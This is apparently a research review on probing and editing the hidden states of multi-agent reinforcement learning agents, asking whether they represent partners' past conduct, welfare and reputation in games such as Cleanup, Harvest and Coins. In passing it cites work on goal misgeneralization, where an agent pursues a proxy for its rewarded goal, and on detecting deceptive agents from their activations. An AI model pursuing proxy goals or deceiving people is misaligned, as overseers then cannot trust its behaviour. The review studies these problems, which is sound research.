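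Clean Up is the only social dilemma of the three. Grupen overwrote every concept in every agent and looked for interventions with similar effects on rewards. Two stood out, both in Agent 1. They changed its estimates of the nearest pollution and of the direction Agent 4 was facing. Agent 4 went back and forth to clean the river, and Agent 1 used these estimates to time its runs to the apples that grew in the area Agent 4 had left. When either estimate was wrong, Agent 1 ran into Agent 2, so those two at first appeared to be coordinating.

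Agent 1 was a free rider that monitored Agent 4, the player doing the cleaning, but nothing in the experiment suggests that it represented Agent 4 as a contributor. The concepts for Clean Up covered positions, directions, and the nearest pollution and apple, but not who had cleaned or how much reward anyone had received. The networks also had no memory, so Agent 1 could not have kept a record of Agent 4's cleaning.

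The method's main drawback is that researchers must choose the concepts in advance. With λ at 0.5 or below, the policies earned as much as ordinary PPO agents. They did worse above 0.75, and in most settings they earned nothing at 5 or more. The estimates can also carry information beyond the concepts they are named after. Grupen checked for this in Clean Up by replacing all the estimates with the true values. Rewards fell slightly, so the agents had been passing a little extra information through the bottleneck.

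A bottleneck policy with memory and a concept for each partner's recent cleaning would be another good positive control. Overwriting the concept would show whether the agent uses it, and a researcher could then check whether probing and editing an earlier layer gives the same answer.

Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue against building interpretability into agents. They think such designs are too rigid for large systems, tend to reduce performance and miss behaviour that nobody anticipated. They recommend methods that work on trained networks, including probes, edits to hidden states and circuit tracing. Their paper reports no experiments, and Grupen's results count against the performance claim, at least in small games. The objection about unanticipated behaviour is stronger, as the missing concepts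 in Clean Up show. Poupart and colleagues also acknowledge that methods applied after training are hard to evaluate without a known correct explanation to compare their results with, which agents with a built-in tally would provide.

### Ordinary agents

An agent trained only on its own reward may have no use for a record of past play, so a researcher should first find out whether memory helps it. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) tested this in 37 scenarios from popular benchmarks. They trained agents with and without memory, each from ten random starting points. Memory significantly improved rewards in only 16 of the 37 scenarios. It helped in none of the 16 versions of Overcooked, although some hide information from the players by design.

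Yet in all 37 scenarios, the agents' history helped predict their actions better than the current observation alone. Tessera and colleagues measured this as the information that history and action share once the observation is known. But they counted a result as positive if the highest value across agents and training methods exceeded the average for shuffled actions, a low bar that noise alone would often clear. The comparison of rewards is more reliable, and it suggests that a probe may well find traces of the past in agents that gain nothing from them.

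All of these benchmarks are cooperative, so they don't show how often memory matters in social dilemmas. Comparing their Overcooked result with that of Mon-Williams and colleagues, who decoded partners' working speeds from recurrent agents in the same game, also requires care. Those agents met many different partners, 46 in the evaluation alone, and an agent gains more from remembering what its partners do when it keeps meeting new ones.

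Direct evidence from these social dilemmas seems to be missing. A single arXiv query on 6 December 2026, restricted to papers since 2025, returned eight results. None appears to probe agents trained in Coins, Cleanup or Harvest for a partner's past contributions, defections or reward, or to alter such a variable and observe the effect. A wider search might find such a study. The closest match was a study by Mon-Williams and colleagues, in which the players share all their rewards.

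The experiment would be feasible with existing methods, and Coins is the natural place to start. The choice of partners matters most. Selfish agents that train only with one another become constant defectors and have no use for a record of their partner's behaviour, so the training partners should include some that always cooperate, some that always steal and some that follow Lerer and Peysakhovich's tally rule, all identical in appearance. An agent earns more by stealing from a partner that never retaliates or never stops stealing, and more by cooperating with one that follows the tally rule. To do well with all of them, it must work out which kind it has met and remember it. It would need to track whether the partner's thefts followed its own, because the tally rule also steals when it punishes, so a simple count of thefts would not be enough.

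The researcher would then compare the agents' rewards with those of memoryless agents trained against the same partners, and stop if memory made no difference. Otherwise, the researcher would show recorded games to the trained agents and all the control networks, and train separate probes to predict the number of recent thefts, whether those thefts were retaliation, the partner's next move, and the partner's recent reward. The recordings need partners whose behaviour changes during a game. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), a probe decoded an opponent's history from a language model with perfect accuracy, but every history was either all cooperation or all defection. A trial run that needs less work could use the recurrent agents in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), which already play the prisoner's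 dilemma with access to the full history.

If the agent is playing an unconditional cooperator, adding the direction for "this partner retaliates" should make it leave the partner's coins alone, even though stealing would be safe. Removing the direction while it plays a retaliator should make it steal and be punished. Edits of the same size along random directions should have neither effect. The researcher would need at least ten training runs, because Allchin's edits worked in only some runs.

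Cleanup allows a stricter comparison. The researcher could prepare pairs of recordings that end in identical pictures, with the same waste in the river and every player in the same place, but in which a different player did the cleaning. A memoryless network must end both recordings in the same hidden state, so a probe on that state can identify the cleaner no better than chance. If a probe can identify the cleaner from a recurrent agent's hidden state, swapping the part of the state that carries this information between the two recordings should change which player the agent fines.

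## Agents given a stake in others' reward

Imitators and Reciprocators earn extra reward for matching or repaying a partner's conduct. Other agents gain or lose reward according to how well the other players are doing, regardless of what those players did. These agents often cooperate better. Their value estimates probably track others' welfare, at least roughly, but a policy can produce cooperation without tracking it.

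### Envy and guilt

Hughes and colleagues adapted a model of fairness by the economists Fehr and Schmidt. In a group of five, each agent receives

u = r − (α/4) Σ max(eⱼ − e, 0) − (β/4) Σ max(e − eⱼ, 0),

where r is its own reward from the game at this step, e is a running total of its recent rewards, and eⱼ is the same total for player j. Older rewards gradually fade from the totals. The α term resembles envy, because it costs the agent reward when others are ahead. The β term resembles guilt, because it costs the agent reward when it is ahead itself. The best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. Suppose an agent's total is 3, one other player has 5 and the remaining three have 1 each. The envy term costs 5/4 × 2 = 2.5, and the guilt term costs 0.05/4 × 6 = 0.075.

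Guilt worked best in Cleanup, where two agents in a group of five guilty agents consistently cleaned the river. In Jaques and colleagues' comparison, inequity-averse agents earned about three times as much as ordinary agents in this game. Envy did not help there, because fining a player does not make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, one envious agent among five was enough to keep the apples growing. It fined players that picked too many, although the fines wasted a great deal of reward.

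When Hughes and colleagues delayed the extra reward, its benefit disappeared. In both games, defection brings a reward immediately and does harm later, but the extra reward penalizes the defector or its victims immediately. This makes cooperation easier to learn, which would explain the results even if the trained agents did not estimate anyone's reward.

In a game with two separate rooms, guilty agents also pressed a button that sent their uneaten apples to the other player, even though this left them worse off. But they had trained in that game, so pressing the button could have been a habit.

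### A target for the split

Social value orientation can be written as an angle. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, gave each agent a target angle and reduced its reward when the actual split missed the target:

θ = arctan(others' average reward / own reward),

u = own reward − w × |target − θ|.

An agent with a target angle of 0° is selfish, one with 45° favours equal rewards, and one with 90° is altruistic. McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at a time to play Cleanup or HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples. In the table, an equality of 1 means everyone earned the same.

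| Target angles in the population | HarvestPatch: total reward | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: total reward | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All 0°** | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| **All 45°** | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| **All 90°** | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| **Mixed, averaging 75°** | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The 45° populations earned almost nothing in Cleanup, so a stake in others' reward did not guarantee cooperation. In the 90° populations, most agents worked for others' benefit while a few collected the apples, which explains the low equality.

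McKee and colleagues then examined one successful mixed population in each game. In Cleanup, agents with larger target angles removed more waste, about 1.7 units more per episode for each degree. They also tended to leave for the river while more apples were in view. In HarvestPatch, agents with larger angles spared the last apple in a patch more often and stayed farther from other agents. An agent can protect the apples by keeping its distance, without knowing how well the other agents are doing.

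The angle depends only on the ratio between rewards. An agent that earns 3 while the others average 1 has an angle of 18.4°, and so does an agent that earns 30 while the others average 10. An agent with a target of 90° hits it exactly if it earns nothing and the others earn anything at all. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, used a weighted sum instead:

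u = cos θ × own reward + sin θ × others' average reward.

Here the amount that others earn does affect an agent's reward. If the agent earns 3 and others earn 1, it receives 3 at an angle of 0°, 2.37 at 60° and 1 at 90°.

Madhushani and colleagues trained agents with social value orientation angles of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75° on a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which players gather cooperative or defecting resources before they meet. Agents with larger angles gathered a more cooperative mix, but none learned to adjust to its partner. A selfish agent trained against them therefore learned to defect every time.

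Researchers are still developing such rewards. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) combines social value orientation with a preference for fairness. In *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, Mehta and Shah (2026) used human neural and behavioural data to set the weight of a guilt term. Their agents made the safe choice 45.9 per cent of the time in a two-player lottery game, and people made it 48.4 per cent of the time. Very different internal processes could produce this similar behaviour.

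### Stakes that change every episode

Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, gave agents a new stake in each other's reward in every training episode. A table of weights T determines what agent i receives:

uᵢ = Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ rⱼ,

where each row of T adds up to 1. Each agent sees only a noisy copy of the table, along with how noisy its copy is, and the noise differs from agent to agent. An agent is therefore unsure how much it should care about its partner and how much its partner cares about it.

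Baker's prisoner's dilemma gives an agent 4 for defecting alone, 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −2 for cooperating alone. Suppose an agent's total reward puts weight s on its partner's reward and 1 − s on its own. Against a cooperator, defecting is worth 4(1 − s) − 2s = 4 − 6s and cooperating is worth 2, so cooperating is better when s is above 1/3. The same threshold applies against a defector. Partners in training with s above 1/3 therefore have a reason to cooperate whatever the other agent does, and those with s below 1/3 have a reason to defect. An agent that cannot tell which kind of partner it has met can learn this from how the partner plays.

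For the test, Baker removed the stakes, so each agent received only its own reward, and its input included this information without noise. Agents trained selfishly always defected. Agents trained with random stakes cooperated with copies of themselves, and over ten rounds they defected more often against a constant defector than against a constant cooperator. The results are averages over ten training runs.

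What the agents learned depended on the noise in their copies of the table. When all agents received the same noisy copy, they learned to defect. When they received different copies but knew them to be equally noisy, they cooperated, but often kept cooperating with a partner that always defected. When teammates shared reward almost equally and there was no noise, they never learned to reciprocate.

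The agents therefore continued to reciprocate after the stake that had produced this behavior was removed, but this does not show that they still cared about their partners' reward. Each round of training had a one in ten chance of being the last, which acts like a discount factor γ of 0.9. With these payoffs, a selfish player does best to cooperate with a partner playing grim trigger or tit-for-tat whenever γ is at least 1/2. The agents' input also included both players' last actions, which is enough to play either strategy without estimating reward.

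The method also produced cooperation in Cleanup and Harvest, where the noise did not matter. Baker reports total reward for these games, so the result does not show whether the agents were reciprocating. In a survival game with enough food for two of three agents, a single agent suffered up to 90 per cent of the deaths in an episode. The other two had apparently allied against it.

### What the value estimate has to predict

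With the weighted-sum reward, the value estimate should have two parts:

V = cos θ × V(own) + sin θ × V(others),

where V(own) is the discounted reward the agent will collect and V(others) is the average for the other players. At 60°, the weights are 0.50 and 0.87. An accurate estimate has to reflect how well the others will do, so a probe should find some information about their reward in the network that computes it.

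The other schemes require agents to predict different variables. An envious agent's value estimate has to predict how far others will pull ahead, so the estimate falls as their expected reward rises. A probe might read others' reward very well from such an agent, even though its training encourages it to reduce that reward. McKee and colleagues' agents need to predict how rewards are split more than how large they are. In Baker's method, the value function receives the true table of stakes but the policy never does, so a probe on the value function could find information that is unavailable when the agent acts.

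Even an accurate value estimate may rely on something that only correlates with others' reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game where the only reward was a coin, which was always beside a wall at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent's value estimate was still highest at the end of the level, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference to the estimate. In Cleanup, a clean river and a full orchard predict high rewards for everyone, so a value estimate could rely on those alone.

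### Why the policy may run on a habit

Others' reward affects the policy only through training, where it helps determine which actions become more probable. Suppose an altruistic agent learns to clean whenever the river is dirty. The others get little reward when the river is dirty, so this habit earns about as much as a policy that estimates others' reward and acts on the estimate. Training selects for reward, so it doesn't favor the more complicated policy, and the habit is probably easier to learn.

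The policy and the value estimate can also learn different substitutes for the rewarded goal. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable, the value estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent kept moving right and passed through it all 114 times it got there. Although the reward had been for the coin, the policy had learned to go right and the value estimate had learned to favour the wall.

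An agent's policy can ignore information that its value estimate uses, even when both are computed from the same hidden state. In McKee and colleagues' agents, the policy and the value estimate are separate weighted sums of the same recurrent layer. A simplified layer might contain two numbers, x for the dirtiness of the river and y for others' expected reward. If the value estimate were y − x and the tendency to clean were 3x, a probe would decode y perfectly, yet changing y would not affect the agent's next action.

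Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, found a comparable gap in three language models acting as agents. In 34 to 58 per cent of the situations tested in a navigation task, a linear probe identified the best move but the model chose a worse one. The reverse happened in at most 2 per cent. Adding the probe's direction to the hidden state had limited and inconsistent effects. The values concerned the models' own success, and the models had no training on this task's reward, so the size of the gap may not carry over to agents in Cleanup.

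In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) tested separately the effects of having a stake in a partner's welfare and being able to see it. One agent had access to food and could eat it or pass it to a partner that had none. The energy of each was either high or low, and dropped from high to low with probability 0.1 per step. Yoshida and Man varied whether the agent could see its partner's energy and whether that energy counted, at half weight, in the agent's own reward.

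| | No stake in the partner's energy | Stake in the partner's energy |
|---|---|---|
| **Cannot see it** | rarely passed food | passed food often, whether or not the partner needed it |
| **Can see it** | rarely passed food | passed food mainly when the partner needed it |

An agent that could see its partner's energy but had no stake in it did not use that information to help. A probe might well decode this welfare variable from the agent anyway. An agent that had a stake but could not see its partner's energy kept the partner alive by giving too much food. At best, it could have estimated the partner's need from the time since it last passed food. Five steps after a meal, the chance that the partner's energy is low is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. Passing food frequently would have worked even without that estimate.

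### Reading an agent's orientation from its network

Several arXiv searches found no study that decodes the social value orientation of a reinforcement learning agent from its hidden state. McKee and colleagues and Madhushani and colleagues inferred the effects of orientation from behaviour. The closest attempt is *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024), which compares a network's activity on observations classed as "self" and "other". Its hypothesis is that this activity is less similar across the two classes in deceptive agents than in honest ones. Such a difference would separate deceptive agents from honest ones, but it would not measure how much weight an agent gives to its partner's reward. An agent that ignored its partner could also have very similar activity in both cases.

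A direct test could use agents trained on the weighted-sum reward at 0°, 30°, 60° and 90°, with several training runs at each angle. A single probe would not transfer between their networks, but a researcher could regress each agent's value estimate on the rewards that it and the others later collect. The coefficient on the others' rewards divided by the coefficient on the agent's own should be tan θ, or 1.73 at 60°. The regression needs situations in which the agent does well and the others do badly, and the reverse, because their rewards often rise together in ordinary play. Testing agents trained at 15°, 45° and 75° would then show whether the method measures a graded quantity or only separates selfish agents from altruistic ones.

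That would recover what training put into the value estimate. To test the policy, the researcher would edit the hidden state to represent higher or lower reward for the others and measure how much the agent's actions change. If the policy uses orientation, the effect should grow with the angle. Luo and colleagues had more success when they based edits on how hidden states naturally differ between values than when they used a probe's direction. The equivalent here would be to record hidden states in pairs of situations that differ only in how well the other players are doing.

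A probe meant to detect orientation could easily detect behaviour instead. In Madhushani and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, a probe that detected only whether an agent cooperates would separate the large angles from the small ones. McKee and colleagues' 90° populations are a useful control because all the agents had the same target, but a few collected apples while the rest served the group. A probe that detects orientation should give the same reading for both kinds of agent, not separate them by behaviour. The researcher should also check how well the agents' action frequencies alone predict the angle.

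Unfamiliar games would make the test stricter. *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* reports that some strategies that language models learned from moral rewards in the prisoner's dilemma carried over to other matrix games, though this is evidence only about behaviour. In Cleanup, a researcher could wall the other players off from the orchard so that cleaning no longer benefits them. A 90° agent that acts on others' expected reward should then stop cleaning, while one that cleans out of habit should continue. An agent that has never encountered such walls might also continue because it does not understand them, so it would first need to learn about them in another game.

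## When a probe for others' reward reads something else

Players in the same game often do well or badly together, which complicates any search for a variable that tracks a partner's reward. In Harvest, for example, apples grow back more slowly as a patch thins out, so all players get more reward when the field is full. An agent that represents only the apples will therefore appear to represent its partner's welfare.

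### How well the apples alone would score

Let E be the part of future reward that comes from the state of the field, which all players share. The partner's reward is W = E + u and the agent's own expected reward is V = E + v, where u is due to the partner's luck and skill and v to the agent's. Suppose E has variance 1, u and v each have variance 0.25, and all three are independent. Then W and V each have variance 1.25, and they have covariance 1 with E and with each other.

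The share of variance in W that a linear probe can explain is the squared covariance divided by the product of the two variances:

R² from E = 1² / (1 × 1.25) = 0.80,

R² from V = 1² / (1.25 × 1.25) = 0.64.

So a hidden state that contains nothing specific to the partner would score 0.80, and the agent's own value estimate would score 0.64. If the experimenter changes the game so that W is independent of E and V, both scores fall to zero.

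Team reward, V + W, is harder to rule out. It has a variance of 4.5 and a covariance of 2.25 with W, so it explains 0.90 of the variance in W. When W is independent of V, the total still explains 0.50, because W contributes half of the total's variance. If the hidden state holds both the total and the agent's own reward, a linear probe can subtract one from the other and recover W exactly, although the network itself may never do this subtraction.

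Probes do rely on stand-ins of this kind. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained probes to detect 148 kinds of object in an image network. For each object, such as a horse, they collected images that the probe had wrongly flagged as containing it, and trained a second probe with only those images as positive examples. The second probes still detected the real objects with an average accuracy of 74 per cent, compared with 81 per cent for ordinary probes and 50 per cent for guessing.

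A network may also represent both the apples and the partner's welfare, and a probe can mix the two. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, tested this in language models with restaurant reviews whose opinions of the food and the service agreed 90 per cent of the time. Klein trained probes for the opinion of the service, then tested them on pairs of reviews that differed only in what they said about the food. Among the most accurate probes on one model, changing the opinion of the food moved the "service" score by 46 to 89 per cent of the gap between good and bad service. When the two opinions were uncorrelated in the training reviews, the range was 2 to 28 per cent. A probe for welfare should likewise be trained on games in which the partner's reward and the apples vary separately.

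*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) found that probes identified concepts consistently when the correlation between pairs of concepts in the training data was at most 0.5, and did worse at higher correlations. In the Harvest example, the correlation between E and W is √0.80, or about 0.89.

### Why statistical control is not enough

A researcher might try to correct for the apples afterwards instead of changing the game. Partial regression does this by predicting W from the known stand-ins, then checking whether adding the hidden state improves the prediction.

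Suppose the hidden state holds only E, and the researcher controls for the agent's own expected reward, V. V alone explains 0.64 of the variance in W. Adding the hidden state raises this to 0.80, so the state explains 44 per cent of the variance that V leaves unexplained. The control fails because V is an imperfect measure of E. The agent tracks only the apples, but the researcher might conclude that it tracks its partner's welfare separately from its own expected reward.

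*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates the problem with ice cream and swimming pool deaths, both of which rise on hot days. In one simulated set of 120 days, the two had a correlation of 0.49. Controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt reduced this only to 0.33, while controlling for the recorded temperature removed it. Over 10,000 simulations, the noisy ratings left a false but statistically significant relationship 92 per cent of the time. More data makes this worse, because the remaining correlation is more likely to be significant in a larger sample. Researchers can generate millions of frames of Harvest, so a significant result after such a correction means very little.

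The number of apples would be a better control than V, but a linear correction for it would still leave some of the apples' influence in the data, because players can reach different patches and the chance of regrowth changes in steps.

Slow change over time can also produce false matches. In *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018) simulated neurons whose firing rates drifted at random, independently of the task. A standard analysis classified 42 per cent of them as representing the value of an action, when chance should have produced about 10 per cent. The values and firing rates had drifted together by accident, and the same could happen with a recurrent agent's hidden state and the apples in a field. *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, a reply, accepts that such slow changes make value signals hard to demonstrate.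 It describes a check that Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein used, which pairs neural activity with behaviour from other sessions. The equivalent for Harvest is to pair hidden states with the partner's rewards at the same step of other episodes, which also shows how much a probe could learn from the time step alone.

### Changing the game

Changing the game works better because the experimenter only has to break the link between the stand-in and the partner's reward, not measure the stand-in perfectly. Six variables are particularly likely to stand in for welfare.

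| Variable | Why it predicts the partner's reward | Change that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| **Resource level** | everyone eats from the same field | keep the field the same and make apples worthless to the partner |
| **Distance to the partner** | players meet where there are apples | move players to random squares and set the partner's payoff independently of position |
| **Time left** | everyone has less reward to come near the end | give every step the same chance of being the last |
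| **Own value estimate** | the same events help both players | vary one player's payoff at a time, or swap the two players' payoffs without notice |
| **Partner's visible actions** | a partner seen eating is usually earning | replay the same actions with a different private multiplier on the partner's payoff |
| **Team reward** | the total includes the partner's share | move reward between players while keeping the total fixed |

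Suppose a private multiplier makes apples worth 0 to the partner in half of the games and 2 in the other half. A field with many apples still predicts a higher reward for the partner on average, so a probe that reads only apples will still score above zero. The experimenter should compare games with identical fields and different multipliers. If the agent's state represents only the apples, the probe must give the same reading in both.

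The partner's behaviour must also stay the same. If apples are worthless to a trained partner, it will stop picking them, and a probe could detect the change in its movements. A scripted partner avoids this problem because it follows the same route whatever the apples are worth.

Experiments on monkeys already use similar designs. In *Cognitive genomics of learning delay and low level of social performance monitoring*, the researchers varied one monkey's chance of reward in some blocks of trials and its partner's in others. They called a neuron "self" or "partner" if it responded to only one monkey's chances, "mirror" if it responded in the same direction to both, and "value" if it responded in opposite directions. In an agent, this procedure would classify a unit that tracks team reward as "mirror". A unit that tracks only the apples would respond in neither kind of block if the field stayed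 the same.

*Neuronal Circuits for Social Decision-Making and Their Clinical Implications* describes another experiment, in which monkeys valued their own reward less as their partner's chance of reward rose. The effect disappeared when an object took the partner's place. In Harvest, an experimenter could similarly replace the partner with a machine that removes apples along the same route but receives no reward.

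Two of the Melting Pot games that Agapiou and colleagues describe help separate an agent's own reward from others' reward. In Externality Mushrooms, eating a red mushroom gives the eater a reward of 1. Eating a blue one gives a reward of 3, divided among everyone except the eater, so in a group of five each of the others gets 0.75. In Daycare, a child can digest only one of two kinds of fruit, while its parent can digest both and cannot tell them apart. The same fruit can therefore have value for the parent but not for the child. However, the parent directly observes how long the child has gone without eating, and gets no reward while the child is having a tantrum from hunger. A probe that decodes the child's hunger from the parent's network may be reading an input that the parent needs for its own reward.

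### What the agent could have worked out

These tests are fair only if the agent can tell that the partner's payoff has changed. If the multiplier is secret and has no visible effect, no network can track it, and a failed probe doesn't show whether the agent represents welfare. The agent needs some evidence, such as a coloured badge on the partner or a chance to watch the partner walk past apples. It must also have learned what that evidence means from games where the partner's reward mattered to the agent.

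An agent can estimate a partner's reward by assuming that the partner is like itself. In *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), an agent infers its partner's goal by finding the goal that would have made its own policy act as the partner did. The agents in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) observe one another's actions during training but not one another's rewards, so each agent uses a model of its own reward to estimate the others' rewards. This works when all the agents have the same reward function. When they don't, the estimate is what the agent itself would receive in the other's place.

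In ordinary Harvest, an apple is worth 1 to everyone, so the two quantities are equal and a probe cannot distinguish them. Making apples worthless to the partner makes them differ. An agent that had only the self-referenced estimate would still treat a partner with plenty of apples as well off.

A partner's concern for others can make its reward harder to infer. A partner that leaves an apple may not want it, or may be leaving it for another agent. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) shows that an observer cannot fully determine agents' rewards without seeing them in several groups, even if it knows how altruistic each agent is. An agent that has trained with one fixed set of partners may therefore lack the evidence to infer their rewards.

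Swapping payoffs without notice tests whether a probe's reading follows the evidence available to the agent. The agent can't know about the swap when it happens, so the reading should change only after the agent has observed the consequences. An immediate change would most likely mean a mistake in the experiment. *Primate Amygdala Neurons Simulate Decision Processes of Social Partners* reports a neuron that behaved as expected. It responded strongly to an object that often brought the partner a reward, and its response declined after an unannounced reversal, when the partner eventually came to prefer the alternative. On those trials alone, the neuron might have been following the partner's choices, but it also tracked the object's value when the recorded monkey was choosing.

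### A gift that the recipient cannot see

The opposite kind of test probes for a fact that the agent cannot know, so a sound probe must fail. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, 2025) introduces a game that could be used for such a test. The game is called the Manitokan task, after a practice among Indigenous nations of the North American plains, who left goods at effigies for others to use.

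Two agents move on a 4-by-4 grid with two locked doors and a single key. Each agent sees only the nine squares centred on itself. An agent that opens its own door earns 0.5, and the door disappears. If both agents open their doors within 150 steps, each earns another 1.0. The agent that uses the key first must therefore drop it for the other. An agent that finds the key cannot tell whether its partner left it there or nobody has touched it yet. Neither agent gains by withholding the key, so this is not a social dilemma.

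Malenfant and Richards tried nine training methods, all with recurrent memory, and the agents trained with each one opened both doors less often than random play. Telling agents whether their own door was open and whether they held the key did not help. Adding an agent's last action to its input helped ordinary policy gradient agents, which then succeeded far more often than random play, though their success varied a lot. The other methods tested with this input still failed. Malenfant and Richards suggest that an agent needs to know that it dropped the key itself to connect that action with the later reward. When they gave agents their last eight actions in scrambled order, success fell almost to zero.

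They also derived a correction to the training update to account for the shared reward's dependence on a partner whose policy is still changing. Agents succeeded most consistently with a version of the correction that uses only their own policy. The agents thus learned to leave gifts with the help of a record of their own actions, though they could not observe their partner's.

A researcher could use the game to test probes by scripting the partner and preparing pairs of episodes. In one episode of each pair, nobody has touched the key. In the other, the partner has used it out of the agent's sight, earned 0.5, and dropped it on the square where it lies in the first episode. The agent sees and does the same things in both episodes until it finds the key. Its hidden state must then be identical in both, so no probe on that state can detect whether the key is a gift or whether the partner has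 been rewarded. With equal numbers of both kinds of episode, accuracy must be 50 per cent, and the R² for the partner's past reward cannot be above zero.

Ordinary episodes are not a strict enough test, because they contain clues to whether a key was a gift. An agent in the middle of the grid sees nine of the sixteen squares, so it may have seen the partner, the key or a missing door. Time is also a clue, since a key found on the third step is very unlikely to be a gift. If 10 per cent of the keys found in the first half of an episode were gifts and 90 per cent of those found later were, a probe that used only the time step would be right for 90 per cent of keys.

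If a probe beats chance on the matched pairs, information must have leaked in from somewhere else. One possible source is the central value network that some of the nine methods use in training, since it receives more than one agent's view. As a positive control, the researcher could train agents with a light that shows whether the partner has opened its door, and check that the probe then succeeds.

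### Whether welfare is more than its cues

One could object that these requirements are too strict. In most of these games, an agent never observes its partner's reward directly, so it can only estimate that reward from cues such as apples, position and movement. Perhaps representing a partner's welfare just means representing those cues.

The objection holds for an agent that has only played ordinary Harvest, where the apples are nearly all it needs. But a welfare variable combines information differently from a bundle of cues. Suppose a scripted partner collects either one apple or three, and a badge shows whether each apple is worth 0 or 2 to the partner. The last column of the table gives the best prediction a linear probe can make if the hidden state holds the number of apples and the value on the badge as separate cues.

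| Apples collected | Worth of each to the partner | Partner's reward | Best prediction from separate cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 5 |

The separate cues explain 83 per cent of the variance, so the overall score would look impressive. The probe is wrong in the first two rows, where it predicts that the partner benefits from extra apples that are worthless to the partner. A welfare variable would have the same value in both rows. Even equal readings in those rows would not be conclusive, because an untrained network may happen to contain something close to the product of the two cues.

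Behaviour provides a stronger test. Researchers who study animals face the same difficulty when they ask whether an animal understands what another can see or merely follows rules about eyes and posture. *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* describes a proposal by the psychologist Andrew Whiten as the closest thing to a criterion both sides could accept. Whiten proposed looking for an "intervening variable", a single internal state that many cues feed into and many responses depend on. With six cues and three responses, separate rules would need 18 links, while an intervening variable would need only nine.

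For an agent with a stake in its partner's reward, the three responses might be leaving apples for the partner, fining players who take them, and passing food to the partner. In a game that involves only passing food, the experimenter first teaches the agent that a new badge means apples are worthless to the partner. The agent then sees the badge in Harvest. If it has a welfare variable, it should stop leaving apples for that partner and stop fining players who take them, with no further training, whereas if it has separate rules, only its food-passing should have changed. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* reports a test based on similar reasoning, in which the barriers were unfamiliar so that the dogs could not rely on established rules. As the title indicates, the dogs did not use what they had learned about the barriers to infer what somebody else could see.

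The agent should also treat different sources of welfare as interchangeable. If it gives up one apple so that its partner gains a reward of 2 from apples, it should do the same when the partner would gain 2 from mushrooms. Editing the decoded variable should shift all of these choices. An agent that passes with apples but not with mushrooms has a variable for how much its partner gets to eat from the field, which is narrower than welfare.

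## Agents that act on a stranger's reputation

An agent that meets a partner for the first time has no shared history to respond to, but it can still favour cooperators if it knows how the partner has treated others. Helping those who have helped others is called indirect reciprocity, because third parties reward the helper, not the player it helped. To do this, an agent needs a record of players it has never dealt with and a rule for updating that record. Two common rules differ on how to judge players who refuse to help a defector.

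### Image scoring and standing

*Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998) models a population whose members meet in random pairs. One player in each pair, the donor, can give up c units of payoff to give the other, the recipient, a larger benefit b. Every player has an image score, a public tally that starts at 0. A donor's score rises by 1 if it helps and falls by 1 if it refuses. Each player's strategy is to help any recipient whose score is at least its own threshold k.

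In a simulation with 100 players and about 2.5 interactions each per generation, the strategy k = 0 replaced all others within 166 generations. With occasional mutations, cooperation rose and fell in cycles. Unconditional helpers spread by chance among the more selective players, and defectors then exploited them.

Image scoring works only if players are likely enough to know each other's scores. In a simplified version, a player's score depends only on its last act as a donor, and players help anyone they know nothing about. Refusing to help saves the donor c. In a long game, a player is a recipient once, on average, before its next turn as donor. If the donor it then meets knows of the refusal with probability q, the player loses qb on average. Helping is therefore the better choice only if q is greater than c/b. When about ten random onlookers saw each interaction, cooperative strategies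 made up 90 per cent of a population of 20 but only 18 per cent of a population of 100.

The main alternative is standing, a rule that *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* attributes to Sugden. Everybody starts in good standing and loses it by refusing to help somebody in good standing. Refusing to help somebody in bad standing does not lower the refuser's standing.

Suppose Ben refuses to help Ana, who has done nothing wrong. Carla then refuses to help Ben. Dan meets Carla and has to decide whether to help her.

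| Event | With image scoring (k = 0) | With standing |
|---|---|---|
| **Ben refuses Ana** | Ben's score falls to −1 | Ben is in bad standing |
| **Carla refuses Ben** | Carla's score falls to −1 | Carla stays in good standing |
| **Dan meets Carla** | Dan refuses | Dan helps |

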